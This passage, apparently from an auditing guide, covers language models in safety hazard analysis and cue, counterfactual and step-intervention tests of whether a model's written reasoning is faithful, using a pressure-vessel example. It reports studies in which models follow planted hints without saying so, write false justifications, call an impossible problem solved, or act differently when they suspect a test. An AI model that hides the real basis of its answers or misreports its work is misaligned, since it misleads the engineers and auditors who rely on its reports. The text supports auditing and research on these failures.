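Smaller studies differ on how much improved instructions help. In *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025) had ChatGPT and Gemini work alone on STPA and on a method that studies how variations in everyday work combine. Neither model applied systems thinking or followed up on its earlier output. In *Safety analysis in the era of large language models*, Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used ChatGPT for STPA of a braking system and an electricity system. They also judged it inadequate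 without human intervention, but concluded that with careful design it could outperform human experts.

More comparisons would help, but suitable reference lists are scarce. *Benchmarking Large Language Model Workflows for Efficient HAZOP Study Generation* (Liang and Sin, 2026) describes workflows that can generate about 200 HAZOP rows in 20 minutes. The paper relies on experts' qualitative judgement to assess the output because few industrial HAZOPs are available for comparison.

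### Recognising an absurd design

A model can also fail to object when the design itself makes no sense. In the 2025 tests by Heesch and colleagues, one group of questions contained unsuitable features, such as overpowered motors or invalid arrangements of functions. On a scale from 0 to 1, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.3 scored 0.25, GPT-4o scored 0.38 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.63. Most of the models failed to challenge designs that were technically valid but wrong for their purpose, and tended to elaborate on the use case instead of saying no.

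The scores are consistent with a group of only four questions, so one answer could move a score by 0.25, and they are weak evidence about current models. But an office could easily repeat the test by asking its model to analyse a copy of the vessel specification in which the relief valve opens at 3 MPa, well above the 2 MPa design pressure. If the model lists hazards without objecting to the valve, the office has reason to doubt that the model would notice a real mistake of this kind.

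### Searching section by section, and more than once

How an engineer divides the task affects what the model misses. Fraunhofer IKS's *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to reliable hazard identification* warns that a single request for hazards often produces inconsistently structured output that is hard to trace.

*Workflow-Level Design Principles for Trustworthy GenAI in Automotive System Engineering* (Cheng, Liao and colleagues, 2026) reports such omissions in comparisons between versions of long specifications. The first system used one large prompt to summarise a new section, find the matching old text and list the changes. It missed critical changes and sometimes ignored instructions. Larger models reduced these problems but did not eliminate them.

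The customers' documents were confidential, so the researchers demonstrated a replacement system on two versions of Automotive SPICE, a public standard for development processes. Each version has more than 100 pages. The system goes through the later version one section at a time. One step finds the related sections of the earlier version, and another compares the texts and quotes the evidence for each change. The system can also check for specific kinds of change, such as "shall" becoming "may" or a different tolerance.

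Working section by section found far more of the related passages than the single prompt did. Combining the results of three fairly small models raised recall to 0.79. A simple filter then kept only the proposed matches that shared more distinctive words with the new section than randomly chosen sections did, which raised precision to 0.87 and lowered recall slightly.

These figures measure whether the system found the right sections to compare, not whether it found every change in them. Even at the best recall, the system missed about a fifth of the related sections. If the vessel specification changed from full to spot radiography in one of those sections, the comparison could miss the change that matters most.

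Repeating a search with different wording also helps. Chen and Fleming asked four older models to list the sensors, actuators and other control components in 100 patents, as a first step towards STPA. One query found 65.6% of the components on average, and four differently worded queries together found 92.1%. Because combining lists also adds false entries, they then used further queries to check the candidates and decide by vote which to keep.

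The paper argues that omissions fall exponentially with the number of independent queries. If each finds a component with probability p, the chance that at least one of M queries finds it is:

1 − (1 − p)^M

If each query finds a given component with probability p = 0.656, then M = 4 independent queries should find 98.6% of the components and miss 1.4%. The models missed 7.9%, more than five times as many. The queries were evidently not independent, and some components were hard to find however the question was worded. Asking the same model again is worthwhile, but it can't replace a search by someone with different knowledge.

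### Linking each hazard to evidence

A hazard list is easier to check for gaps if each entry shows what it is based on. *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (Gangopadhyay, Adler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that does this for medical devices. Of the 90 papers it reviews on language models in safety engineering, 38 relied mainly on prompts. Recurring problems in the prompt-based work included missed rare hazards, duplicate entries and unstated assumptions.

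In one framework, the model drafts a "source-linked safety item", which combines a statement with its evidence, assumptions, doubts and review history. One example concerns an infusion pump whose alarm sounds late when its tube is blocked, so the patient may receive too little medicine before staff respond. The item links to the alarm requirement, an earlier FMEA entry, a test and a complaint. It also states the assumption that staff rely mainly on the alarm to notice a blockage, which a nurse could confirm or correct.

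Automated checks look for weak evidence, conflicts and duplicates before experts accept, edit or reject each item. When the software or a requirement changes, the system finds the affected items and sends them back for review. These checks mostly examine items that already exist, so, like claim-by-claim checking, they can miss hazards that were left out. An auditor can find more by following the links in reverse, from complaints and requirements to the items that cite them. A complaint or requirement that no item cites is a good place to look for a missing hazard.

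The framework's developers have proposed it but not yet evaluated it. They plan to compare it with simpler uses of a model on unpublished or newly built cases, which the model is less likely to have seen in training. Their measures include coverage of an expert list, unsupported claims and the time experts spend on review. They would treat the expert list as a baseline rather than perfect truth and record disagreements between experts.

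### The competence shadow

The model's draft may also cause an expert to miss hazards. In *The Competence Shadow*, Siddique (2026) argues that a draft narrows what human analysts consider. People who read it first tend to think in its categories, spend their time checking its entries, and doubt any findings of their own that it doesn't include. Managers who see a draft produced in minutes may also allow less time for the analysis.

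The main formula gives the expected share of hazards found when a model drafts the analysis and k people review it:

Q = q_AI + (1 − q_AI) × [1 − (1 − α × β × η × γ × q_h)^k]

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the worked case |
|---|---|---|
| q_AI | Share of hazards the model finds | 0.65 |
| q_h | Share one person finds without the draft | 0.85 |
| α | Share of possible hazards the reviewer still considers after reading the draft | 0.8 |
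| β | Share of effort left for finding new hazards | 0.3 |
| η | Share of new findings the reviewer keeps although the draft lacks them | 0.7 |
| γ | Share of the usual time available | 0.6 |
| k | Number of reviewers | 1 |

With these values, the reviewer finds 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.85, or about 8.6%, of the hazards that the model missed. Together, the model and the reviewer find 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.086, or 68%, of all the hazards. The same person working without the draft would have found 85%.

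Siddique's formula follows from the rules of probability if its assumptions hold. It assumes that all hazards are equally easy to find, that reviewers keep every real hazard the draft lists, and that the four effects multiply. It also assumes that a hazard the model missed is no harder for a person to find than any other. Siddique did not measure the values in the formula. He chose values he considered plausible, partly from research on people's over-reliance on machines, and calls for controlled studies to measure them.

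The result depends heavily on those values. If reading the draft had no effect on the reviewer and the time stayed the same, the total would be 95%, well above what the person finds alone. With the worked case's figures for the model and the person, the draft does harm only if the reviewer loses more than about a third of their ability to find new hazards. The paper also gives 74% as the minimum share of hazards the model must find to avoid lowering quality in the worked case, but its formula gives 84%.

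### When people work first

Siddique's formulas also describe ways a model can widen the search. In the worked case, three people and the model working independently and then combining their lists gives 88%. The paper compares this with 68% for one person reviewing a draft. With three reviewers, the draft-first formula gives 73%, which narrows the gap from 20 percentage points to 15, still a large difference.

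If one person finishes an analysis before asking the model for additions, the result is 90%. This assumes the person has the usual amount of time, but the paper says time pressure can affect this arrangement too. With the same 40% cut as in the draft-first case, the total would be 67%, no better than reviewing a draft. A manager who changes the order of work but keeps the shorter schedule may gain nothing.

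*Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (Nair, Court and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which experts looked for failure modes before using language models. They had already carried out two FMEAs of the Radiation Planning Assistant, software that plans cancer treatment, and one had listed 290 failure modes. Team members then used four models, including ChatGPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to look for more. Of the models' 190 suggestions, the team rejected 44 as irrelevant or not meaningful and removed 67 duplicates, which left 79 new ones.

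The experts scored each new failure mode from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, and multiplied the scores. Three failure modes exceeded the high-risk threshold of 125. The highest-scoring one, at 360, was that staff might skip a quality check because they assumed the software or a colleague had done it. The other two also concerned unclear responsibility. Users at two South African centres found these risks plausible but said their own procedures made them less likely.

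The models were much less useful for ranking the risks. Their scores averaged 110, compared with 36 for the experts. The two rankings agreed barely more than chance, scoring 0.53 on a measure where 0.5 is chance.

The study shows that models can add hazards to a thorough expert analysis, but it doesn't show that the models were needed to find them. It had no comparison group of experts who searched again without a model, and an earlier FMEA had included a similar missed check with a different cause. Nair and colleagues also did not measure how many of the experts' original failure modes the models would have found. Their results are compatible with the competence shadow because the original experts worked without seeing a model's draft.

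An auditor can't tell from a finished hazard list whether people or the model wrote the first draft, so the record should include the order of work and the time allowed. If the model did, an engineer who hasn't seen the draft can fill in the guide-word table for one part of the plant. Any serious hazard that appears only in the engineer's table is a reason to repeat the search for the other parts.

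## Change the inputs to test whether the stated reason decides the answer

The auditor has corrected the joint efficiency and looked for missing loads, but still doesn't know whether the 8 mm on the old drawing led the model to recommend 8 mm plate. The drawing isn't mentioned in the justification, so the auditor can find out only by running the model again without the drawing. This takes dozens of runs, so the auditor should first decide whether the audit needs the answer.

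### When an audit needs faithfulness

One view is that if someone can check all of a justification, it can be judged without knowing how the model reached it. *Position* (2025), a paper that warns against treating a model's intermediate text as its thinking, argues that trust in a solution should come from verifying the solution. Fok (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, similarly concludes that an explanation helps people who make decisions with AI advice only if it lets them verify the answer. The vessel fits this view because the auditor found the required thickness from the code and the specification, and learning how the model reached 8 mm would not change that thickness.

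The weak point is that someone must be able to check everything. Fok adds that most tasks don't allow easy verification, whatever the explanation. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, asked 19 students to judge whether a model's answers to competition-level maths problems were right. The students were correct 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the justification. Each student made only eight judgements of each kind, so the difference could easily be chance, but there is no sign that the justifications helped. In a larger comparison that used language models as judges, the most accurate models tended to write justifications that were less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. These results are evidence against approving a calculation because it reads well, but they are little evidence either way about an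 engineer who recalculates it from the specification.

The opposing view is that faithfulness matters when nobody can recalculate a judgement, when the auditor checks only a sample, or when someone will trust the model on the next case. Some of these arguments are stronger than others.

Suppose a model rates a leak as minor, citing the ten minutes that operators have to respond. No formula gives this rating, so the model may have chosen it because the client hoped for a low one, then used the ten minutes to justify it. That possibility matters if the reviewer only asks whether ten minutes sounds reasonable, but not if a second engineer rates the leak without reading the model's reasons.

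Sampling doesn't always require faithfulness either. If an auditor recalculates 30 randomly chosen shells out of 300 and finds no errors, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than about 10% of the shells are wrong, however the model reached its answers. But the auditor needs faithfulness to argue that the other 270 are right because the model always takes the joint efficiency from UW-12.

The argument about the next case is the strongest, because nobody can sample work that doesn't exist yet.

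In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) try to combine the two views. They recommend that people evaluate a model's explanations as arguments, not as accounts of how the model reached its decision. But they also say that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. That seems too strong for a calculation when someone has verified every premise.

For this one shell, then, the auditor doesn't need the model's stated reasoning to be faithful. But if the design office plans to use the model on a series of similar vessels, most of them with old drawings attached, it needs to know how the drawings affect the answers.

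### How to run a cue test

*Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways in which a model's answers should be consistent. The first is invariance, which means that an irrelevant change to the input should not change the answer. An auditor can test this by removing a superseded drawing, since the thickness on it should not determine the thickness of the new plate. The second is equivariance, which means that a relevant change, such as a different radiography requirement, should alter the answer in a corresponding way.

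A cue test adds or removes a hint and then looks at both the answer and the justification:

1. Choose a cue that points to a wrong answer.
2. Run the same prompt many times with the cue and many times without it, changing nothing else.
3. Compare how often the model gives the cued answer.
4. Among the runs with the cue that gave this answer, count the justifications that mention the cue's influence.

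*CRoS* (2026) uses hints that point to a wrong answer because, if the model answers correctly without the hint and switches to the wrong answer with it, the hint is the likely cause. The paper also uses open-ended questions, because a model can pick the hinted multiple-choice option by luck. The old drawing is a fairly good cue by these standards, since the 8 mm it shows is too thin with spot radiography. But plates come in only a few standard sizes, so some runs will reach 8 mm without seeing the drawing.

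*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) defines an explanation as faithful if it mentions the changed factor when that factor changed the decision and omits it when it made no difference. A justification that credits the drawing when the drawing had no effect would therefore also fail.

Asking the model afterwards whether it noticed the drawing is a poor substitute for changing the inputs. In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), models asked whether they had noticed the hint said yes 99.4% of the time. According to the paper, they may have said so only because the question mentioned hints.

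Two papers give good reason to suspect an old drawing in particular. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) studies cases in which a model answers correctly without an outdated document but wrongly with it. The document was once correct, unlike a planted falsehood. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) summarises evidence that an initial number pulls a model's later estimates towards it, as it does with people. Models with low confidence in their answers are susceptible even when those answers are accurate.

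### How often models mention the cue

An experiment by Turpin and colleagues (2023), which Barez and colleagues summarise, made the cue test well known. The researchers reordered the options in the prompt's example multiple-choice questions so that the right answer was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose B on new questions, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models explained their wrong answers in detail and never mentioned the pattern.

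Chen and colleagues (2025), at Anthropic, planted six kinds of hints in multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its chain of thought about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. They also rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints. According to Exame (2026), the models often wrote false justifications for these answers instead of mentioning the hints.

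*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended this work to 12 models that anyone can download, using 498 questions and the same six kinds of hints. When a hint drove the answer, the model's reasoning acknowledged it between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. Young also describes an earlier study of 445 logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 mentioned harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. If other models behave similarly, testing a model with a wrong drawing could overstate how often it acknowledges relying on a correct one.

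DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study, nearly twice its earlier 39%. The increase doesn't show that the model became more faithful, because the prompts, the model version and the method of judging all differed. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) tested how much the judging matters by applying three methods to the same 10,276 cases. A search for set phrases found that 74.4% acknowledged the hint. Adding a panel of three language models to catch what the search missed raised this to 82.6%. The rate was 69.7% when Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the hint served as a reason for the answer.

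The methods differed most on hints in which a professor suggests an answer. The search and panel counted 97.3% of these cases as acknowledged, while Claude Sonnet 4 counted 53.9%. Many models evidently mentioned the professor without presenting the suggestion as a reason. The choice of method also changed Qwen3.5-27B's rank from first to seventh. Rates from different studies are therefore not comparable, and an auditor should decide what counts as acknowledgment before reading any results. For the vessel, "the existing drawing shows 8 mm" should not count unless the justification connects the drawing with the choice of plate.

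Which text the auditor can read also matters. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) took 10,506 cases where a model had followed a misleading hint and searched the chain of thought and the final answer separately for words related to the hint.

| | Answer mentions the hint | Answer does not |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought mentions the hint | 32.4% | 55.4% |
| Chain of thought does not | 0.5% | 11.8% |

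In 55.4% of cases, the reasoning mentioned the hint but the answer did not. The rate was 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash and 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B, and none of GPT-OSS-120B's 819 answers mentioned the hint. The 55.4% may be too high, because the search accepted common words such as "source", "pattern" and "evaluation", which can appear in long reasoning without referring to the hint. But the gap between reasoning and answers is large, and a design office that uses a hosted model usually sees only the answer and perhaps a summary of the reasoning. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) reports a related mismatch, in which a model notices that an engineering problem is impossible and still reports it as solved.

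Most of these experiments put the hint in the user's message. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) also put cues in the results of tool calls, which is how a model often receives a file. The cues showed a person's preferences, for example on a political question. Some stated the preference in a summary, and others left the model to infer it from raw material such as emails or notes. Among the answers that followed the preference, the researchers measured how often the chain of thought stated a decision to follow it.

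All 15 models stated it less often when the cue came from a tool than when it came from the user, and less often for raw material than for a summary. The difference between user and tool ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. An old drawing that software fetches from a project folder is raw material from a tool, the combination with the lowest rates. The comparison is loose because a political preference is a different kind of information from a plate thickness.

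Telling the models to name the source of everything they used did not reliably fix the problem. Gema and colleagues measured how often a model followed the cue without saying so in its reasoning. The instruction narrowed the gap in this rate between cues from a tool and cues from the user for seven models, and widened it for four. For four of the seven, the gap narrowed mostly because the instruction made the models less open about cues from the user.

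Whether a model mentions a cue can also depend on the cue's form. In *Unspoken Hints* (2025), GPT-4o and Gemini 2 Flash mentioned hints written as equations far more often than hints that gave only the answer. The 8 mm on the drawing gives only the answer, so a model may be less likely to mention it than a cue that included the calculation.

### Whether leaving out the cue makes the reasoning unfaithful

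*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) argues that these experiments count incomplete explanations as unfaithful. A short text can't cover everything the model computes, so the reasoning may omit the hint and still describe real causes of the answer.

The researchers offer three kinds of evidence. First, under other measures, which alter the reasoning or the model's memory of it, many of the supposedly unfaithful chains of thought counted as faithful, more than half for some models. Second, models were more likely to mention the hint at least once when they were run repeatedly. For Gemma 3 4B and a hint from a professor, the chance was close to 90% over 16 attempts. Third, when the researchers removed the hint but kept the reasoning the model had written under its influence, the hinted answer remained more likely than before the hint was given, so the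 reasoning had carried part of the hint's effect without mentioning it.

In the vessel example, the drawing might lead the model to write a joint efficiency of 1.0, and that value might then produce 7.31 mm and the 8 mm plate. The calculation would be a cause of the answer, but the justification would still leave out why the model used 1.0. The office needs to know that before it uses the model on the next vessel.

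The evidence from repeated runs is weaker than it looks, because a model that mentions the hint in only 13% of runs has about a 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 independent runs. An engineer normally files one justification, not the most open of 16. Zaman and Srivastava recognise that their measure might select favourable runs, but they argue against this explanation because mentions of other hints, such as one hidden in the question's metadata, hardly increased with more attempts in the smaller models. That pattern shows that the type of hint matters, but a single filed justification can still omit the hint.

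Only 36% of the mentions their automated judge reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. The researchers repeated the comparison with other measures on cases where the reasoning contained no words from the hint, and their conclusions held.

Barez and colleagues accept that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness, but reply that any notable amount is still dangerous. Both sides can be right. A low rate of mentions proves that a reader can't rely on the reasoning to reveal a cue that mattered, but not that the rest of the reasoning is false. The auditor should therefore report how many justifications mentioned the drawing, and not present that share as the model's faithfulness percentage.

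### The drawing test on the vessel

Suppose the auditor runs the original prompt 20 times with the drawing attached and 20 times without it.

| | Recommends 8 mm | Recommends another thickness |
|---|---|---|
| With the drawing | 17 | 3 |
| Without the drawing | 4 | 16 |

The model recommends 8 mm in 85% of runs with the drawing and 20% without it, a difference of 65 percentage points. The 95% margin of error is:

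1.96 × √(0.85 × 0.15 / 20 + 0.20 × 0.80 / 20) = 0.235

The difference is therefore 65 points, plus or minus about 24. The formula is rough for such small samples, but even the low end, 41 points, is a large effect.

Only 3 of the 17 justifications for 8 mm mention the drawing. That is 18%, but with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 43%. The other 14 are not all unfaithful, because the model sometimes recommends 8 mm without the drawing. Based on the runs without it, about 4 of the 17 would have recommended 8 mm anyway, and the drawing changed the other 13 or so. Even if all three mentions are among those 13, about ten justifications omit the input that determined the answer.

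Removing the drawing changes more than one number, and Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that models can react to prompt changes as small as a missing comma. The auditor therefore still has to rule out that something other than the missing thickness changed the answer. One useful control is to attach the same drawing with the thickness blanked out. If the model then recommends 8 mm about as rarely as it does without the drawing, the change came from removing the thickness rather than the file.

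Another version of the drawing could show 12 mm. If many recommendations then move to 12 mm, the evidence that the drawing influences them becomes very strong. A check for unsafe plates would miss this problem, because a 12 mm plate would be safe but needlessly heavy.

*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) similarly edits images, then compares how far each edit shifts the answer probabilities with whether the explanation mentions the edited feature. An explanation that repeats the whole input would do well on a simple count of edited features mentioned, but it does badly on this comparison because it also mentions features that made no difference. An auditor should be equally wary of a justification that lists every attachment.

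The simplest remedy is to leave old drawings out of the prompt. If the engineer needs an old drawing for its nozzle positions, they can blank out the thickness or mark the drawing as superseded, with the date. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) summarises evidence that stating explicitly when old evidence stops applying helps larger models. The office should then repeat the 20 runs, because a label that helps one model may not help another.

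### Change a factor that the justification calls decisive

The cue test looks for an influence that the justification leaves out. A counterfactual input test starts from an influence that it names:

1. Pick a factor that the justification calls decisive.
2. Write down what the answer should become if that factor changes.
3. Change it everywhere in the input and leave the rest alone.
4. Run the model several times and compare the answers with the prediction.

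The prediction has to come before the runs. Otherwise it is easy to find a reason why any answer fits.

The model's original justification gives the auditor little to test, because it sets the joint efficiency to 1.0 without explaining why. Taken literally, it implies a required thickness of 7.31 mm whatever the specification requires for radiography. Suppose, however, that one of the runs with the drawing recommends 10 mm, and explains that E is 0.85 because the specification calls for spot radiography. This is a reason that the auditor can test. If plate comes in steps of 2 mm, the predictions are:

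| Change to the specification | If radiography sets E, as stated | If the model copies the drawing |
|---|---|---|
| No radiography | 10.48 mm required, so 12 mm plate | 8 mm plate |
| Full radiography | 7.31 mm required, so 8 mm plate | 8 mm plate |
| New project number only | 8.61 mm required, so 10 mm plate | 8 mm plate |

Removing the radiography requirement is the more useful change. If the justification is faithful, the required thickness should rise to 10.48 mm. Asking for full radiography would prove little about the choice of plate, because both explanations lead to an 8 mm plate. The new project number is a control and should not affect the answer.

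The auditor should replace the old requirement, not add a correction below it. *When Context Changes* (2026) tested models on inputs that reassigned the same variable several times. Of 333 wrong answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a small older model, 331 gave an earlier value of that variable. If "spot radiography" remains anywhere in the prompt and the model keeps using 0.85, the auditor can't tell whether the model picked up the old line or its justification was never true.

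Herrewijnen and colleagues note that a model may also ignore the changed text and answer from what it learned in training, or refuse a request that looks unnatural. The changed specification should therefore be one an engineer might write.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, used this kind of test to measure how much explanations reveal. They gave 18 models descriptions of, for example, a patient who might have heart disease, and asked for a yes-or-no answer with an explanation. Other models then predicted how the first model would answer for a similar patient who differed in one or two features. They made each prediction once with the explanation and once without it. The researchers calculated the gain as a share of the possible improvement:

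gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise the accuracy of predictions from 80% to 86%, they correct 0.06 / 0.20, or 30%, of the wrong predictions. Across 7,000 pairs of questions, this share ranged from 11% to 37%, depending on the model that wrote the explanations. A model's own explanation also helped more than one from a different model that gave the same answer. This is some of the best evidence that explanations contain information about what a model will do next, but they still left at least 63% of the wrong predictions uncorrected.

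Between 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predicting models got the next answer wrong. In one example, a car could continue straight and kill four men, or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it would follow a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, although a reader of the first explanation would have expected it to continue again.

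Each model answered each question only once, so some of these failures may reflect chance instead of a misleading explanation. An auditor can tell the two apart by repeating the unchanged prompt. If the model recommends 10 mm in only 12 of 20 identical runs, one surprising answer after a change is weak evidence that the explanation was misleading.

If the thickness rises to 10.48 mm every time, radiography influences the answer as stated. But the drawing might still influence the choice of plate, so the auditor also needs the cue test.

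### What a null result shows

Suppose the auditor removes the radiography requirement and all 20 runs report 10.48 mm. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the model will always respond correctly. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in 20 independent runs is (1 − p)^20. Setting this equal to 5% gives:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) = 0.139

A failure rate of up to about 14% is therefore still possible at 95% confidence. Bringing that limit below 5% takes 59 runs without a failure.

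A cue test that finds no difference is even less conclusive. If the model had recommended 8 mm in 4 of 20 runs with the drawing and 4 of 20 without it, the difference would be 0, plus or minus about 25 points, so the drawing might still change one answer in four. Narrowing the margin to 10 points would take about 125 runs with the drawing and 125 without it. Gema and colleagues make the same point about their own results. A difference may still exist when an interval includes zero, and someone has to decide in advance how small a difference must be to be acceptable.

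An auditor who repeats one prompt also learns only about that prompt. Runs on the same case tend to resemble each other, so Gema and colleagues calculate their margins from whole scenarios, not individual runs. An office that has time for 100 runs will usually learn more about its vessels by testing 20 of them five times each than by testing one vessel 100 times.

A null result can have other causes. The 8 mm might also appear in an email or an equipment list, so removing the drawing would leave the cue in place. The model might also behave differently because it suspects a test. Exame reports that, in an OpenAI study, six models voiced this suspicion in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, but in 4.6% to 23.5% of the sessions examined from real use of the company's coding tool. Reusing the original prompt with one realistic change is less likely to raise suspicion than inventing a new puzzle.

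Finally, a cue test covers only the cue the auditor varies. If the engineer's message also said that the client hoped for thin plate, the drawing test would not show whether that remark affected the answer. The record should therefore list the untested inputs alongside the test results.

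## Test whether the written reasoning produced the answer

The drawing test showed that the 8 mm on the old drawing changes the recommendation, but not how the written reasoning contributed. The model may have settled on 8 mm before writing anything, in which case the calculation made no difference. Or the drawing may have led it to write a joint efficiency of 1.0, and the calculation then produced the 8 mm. To find out which happened, the auditor keeps the inputs the same and changes the reasoning.

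A test like this, called a step intervention, requires the full chain of thought and a way to make the model continue from an edited copy. The main vendors return only a summary or nothing, so an auditor can usually run step interventions only on a model the office has downloaded, and the results apply only to that model. Pasting edited reasoning into a new prompt is a poor substitute because, as Jia and Mu (2026) point out in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, a model asked for its answer in a separate turn can work the problem out again from the original question.

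### Four ways to change the reasoning

Lanham and colleagues (2023) popularized several of these tests, including stopping the model early, inserting an error and paraphrasing. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) cites those results as evidence that chains of thought may be unfaithful, especially in larger models. Later researchers added resampling, in which the model continues many times from the same point.

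Suppose the vessel calculation came from a downloaded model, and its chain of thought has four lines:

1. The shell is a thin cylinder under internal pressure, so UG-27 applies.
2. The joint efficiency E is 1.0.
3. The required thickness is 7.31 mm.
4. The next standard plate is 8 mm.

| Test | Change to the reasoning | Result if the plate depends on the reasoning | Result if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
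| Stop early | Cut everything after line 1 and ask for the plate at once. | The answers vary. | 8 mm |
| Insert an error | Change E to 0.70 in line 2 and delete the later lines. | 12 mm | 8 mm |
| Paraphrase | Reword lines 1 to 3 and delete line 4. | 8 mm | 8 mm |
| Resample | Run the model many times from just before line 2 and from just after it. | The share of 8 mm answers usually changes. | The share stays the same. |

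If the model answers 8 mm right after line 1 in nearly every run, it did not need to write the other lines. They could still describe what it did, because it may have done the same calculation without writing it down. If the early answers are mostly something else when you repeat the test without the drawing, the drawing supplied the answer without help from the written calculation.

When inserting an error, the auditor has to delete everything after the edited line. Otherwise the model can copy the old 7.31 mm result. With E at 0.70, the required thickness is 10.48 mm, so a model that relies on its own text should recommend 12 mm plate. If it recommends 8 mm without comment, it has ignored the edited line. It may also correct the error by writing that spot radiography gives 0.85, then recommend 10 mm.

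Paraphrasing a line of the reasoning tests for a different fault. If the answer changes when the auditor replaces "E is 1.0" with "take E as unity", the model was responding to the line's wording rather than its meaning. An unchanged answer proves little, since a model that ignores its written reasoning would also give 8 mm.

Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, show why the auditor can't skip these tests and simply read the text. They trained very small models on sums with one written step, in arithmetic that wraps round at 97:

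2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96

A model can get 96 by working out 18 − 19, which is −1 and wraps round to 96, or it can print the same line but get 96 directly from the original sum. If someone changes the 18 in the written step to 30, a model that follows the step answers 11, and a model that ignores it still answers 96.

Wang and colleagues found that models followed the written step when it was nearly always correct in the training data, but learned to skip it once random errors in that step passed a certain level. The models had only three layers, so we can't infer a threshold for commercial systems from theirs, but the experiment shows that ordinary training can produce either behaviour.

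### How much one step matters

Du and colleagues measure a step's importance as:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here s is the prompt and all the reasoning up to some point, and a is the next step. V(s) is the chance that the model reaches its original final answer if it continues from s. Q(s, a) is the same chance once the model has written step a. The difference, A, is how much that step raised or lowered the chance. The researchers estimated these chances by having the model finish its response 50 times from each point.

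A model's chain of thought on a competition geometry problem contained two similar-looking self-checks. The first raised the possibility of an error in the problem setup, and the probability of the model's final answer did not change. The second, later on, raised the possibility that the error was in the coordinates of point A. The model found a wrong sign there, and the probability rose from about 52% to about 94%, an importance of 0.42.

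An auditor could measure the line "the joint efficiency E is 1.0" in the same way, with 50 continuations from before the line and 50 from after it. Suppose the shares that recommend 8 mm are:

| | Before the line (V) | After the line (Q) | Importance (A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the drawing | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Without the drawing | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.70 |

The line clearly determines the plate when the drawing is not attached, but has no detectable effect when it is. The 95% margin of error is about 0.13 with the drawing and 0.14 without it.

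Du and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they gave a small model 100 accounts of personal conflicts and asked whether the writer was in the wrong. At least one reasoning step mattered to the answer in 58% of the responses. When the prompt also suggested an answer, the figure fell to 15%.

However, a low importance doesn't show that the answer didn't depend on the step. V is an average over all the next steps the model might have written, so if the model nearly always writes the same one, Q and V are almost equal. Du and colleagues give the example of a logical expression that the model always evaluates correctly. Working out one part of the expression may be essential, but that step has zero importance.

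The 0.05 in the table therefore has two possible explanations. The drawing may have determined which plate the model recommended regardless of E, or it may have made the model almost certain to write 1.0 for E. Changing E to 0.70 with the drawing still attached can distinguish them. If the recommendation changes to 12 mm, the drawing affects it through the joint efficiency, E, and a reviewer who checks E in every calculation will catch the problem. If the model still recommends 8 mm without comment, even a calculation with the right E could end in the wrong plate, so the reviewer also has to compare the calculated thickness with the recommended plate.

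In thinking mode, the models in this study wrote hundreds of steps and sometimes more than a thousand. Measuring every step of a 300-step response, at 50 continuations each, takes 15,000 runs. An auditor can reduce that number by testing only the lines that set a code value, an assumption or the final choice.

### Picking out the decisive steps by reading

Reading the reasoning and marking the lines that mattered would take much less work. Du and colleagues tested whether language models can do this. They called a step decisive if it very probably changed the chance of the final answer by more than 10 percentage points. In the main comparison, only about 2% of steps were decisive.

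Four models from the Qwen family, the largest with 32 billion parameters, rated the importance of each step from the text. The reference values were estimates, so even a perfect rater could not have achieved a perfect score, and the researchers calculated a realistic maximum. The best model reached about a ninth of that maximum on five sets of mathematics problems and a sixth on another set.

Training the judges on measured importance helped, but mostly for responses with wrong answers. Among the 0.5% of steps that the trained judges rated highest, 55% to 60% were decisive in wrong responses, compared with only 8% to 16% in correct ones. The researchers suggest that decisive steps may be easier to spot in wrong responses because they often state the answer.

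The study used chains of thought from small models and had no human readers. It is still a good reason not to treat a model's answer about which line of a calculation "drove" the result as evidence.

### Easy and hard problems

How much a model depends on its written reasoning varies with the difficulty of the task. Jia and Mu took problems that a model had solved correctly, inserted an error into one step, deleted the rest and had the model continue. Their main model, Gemma 2 9B, ended with a wrong answer in these shares of cases:

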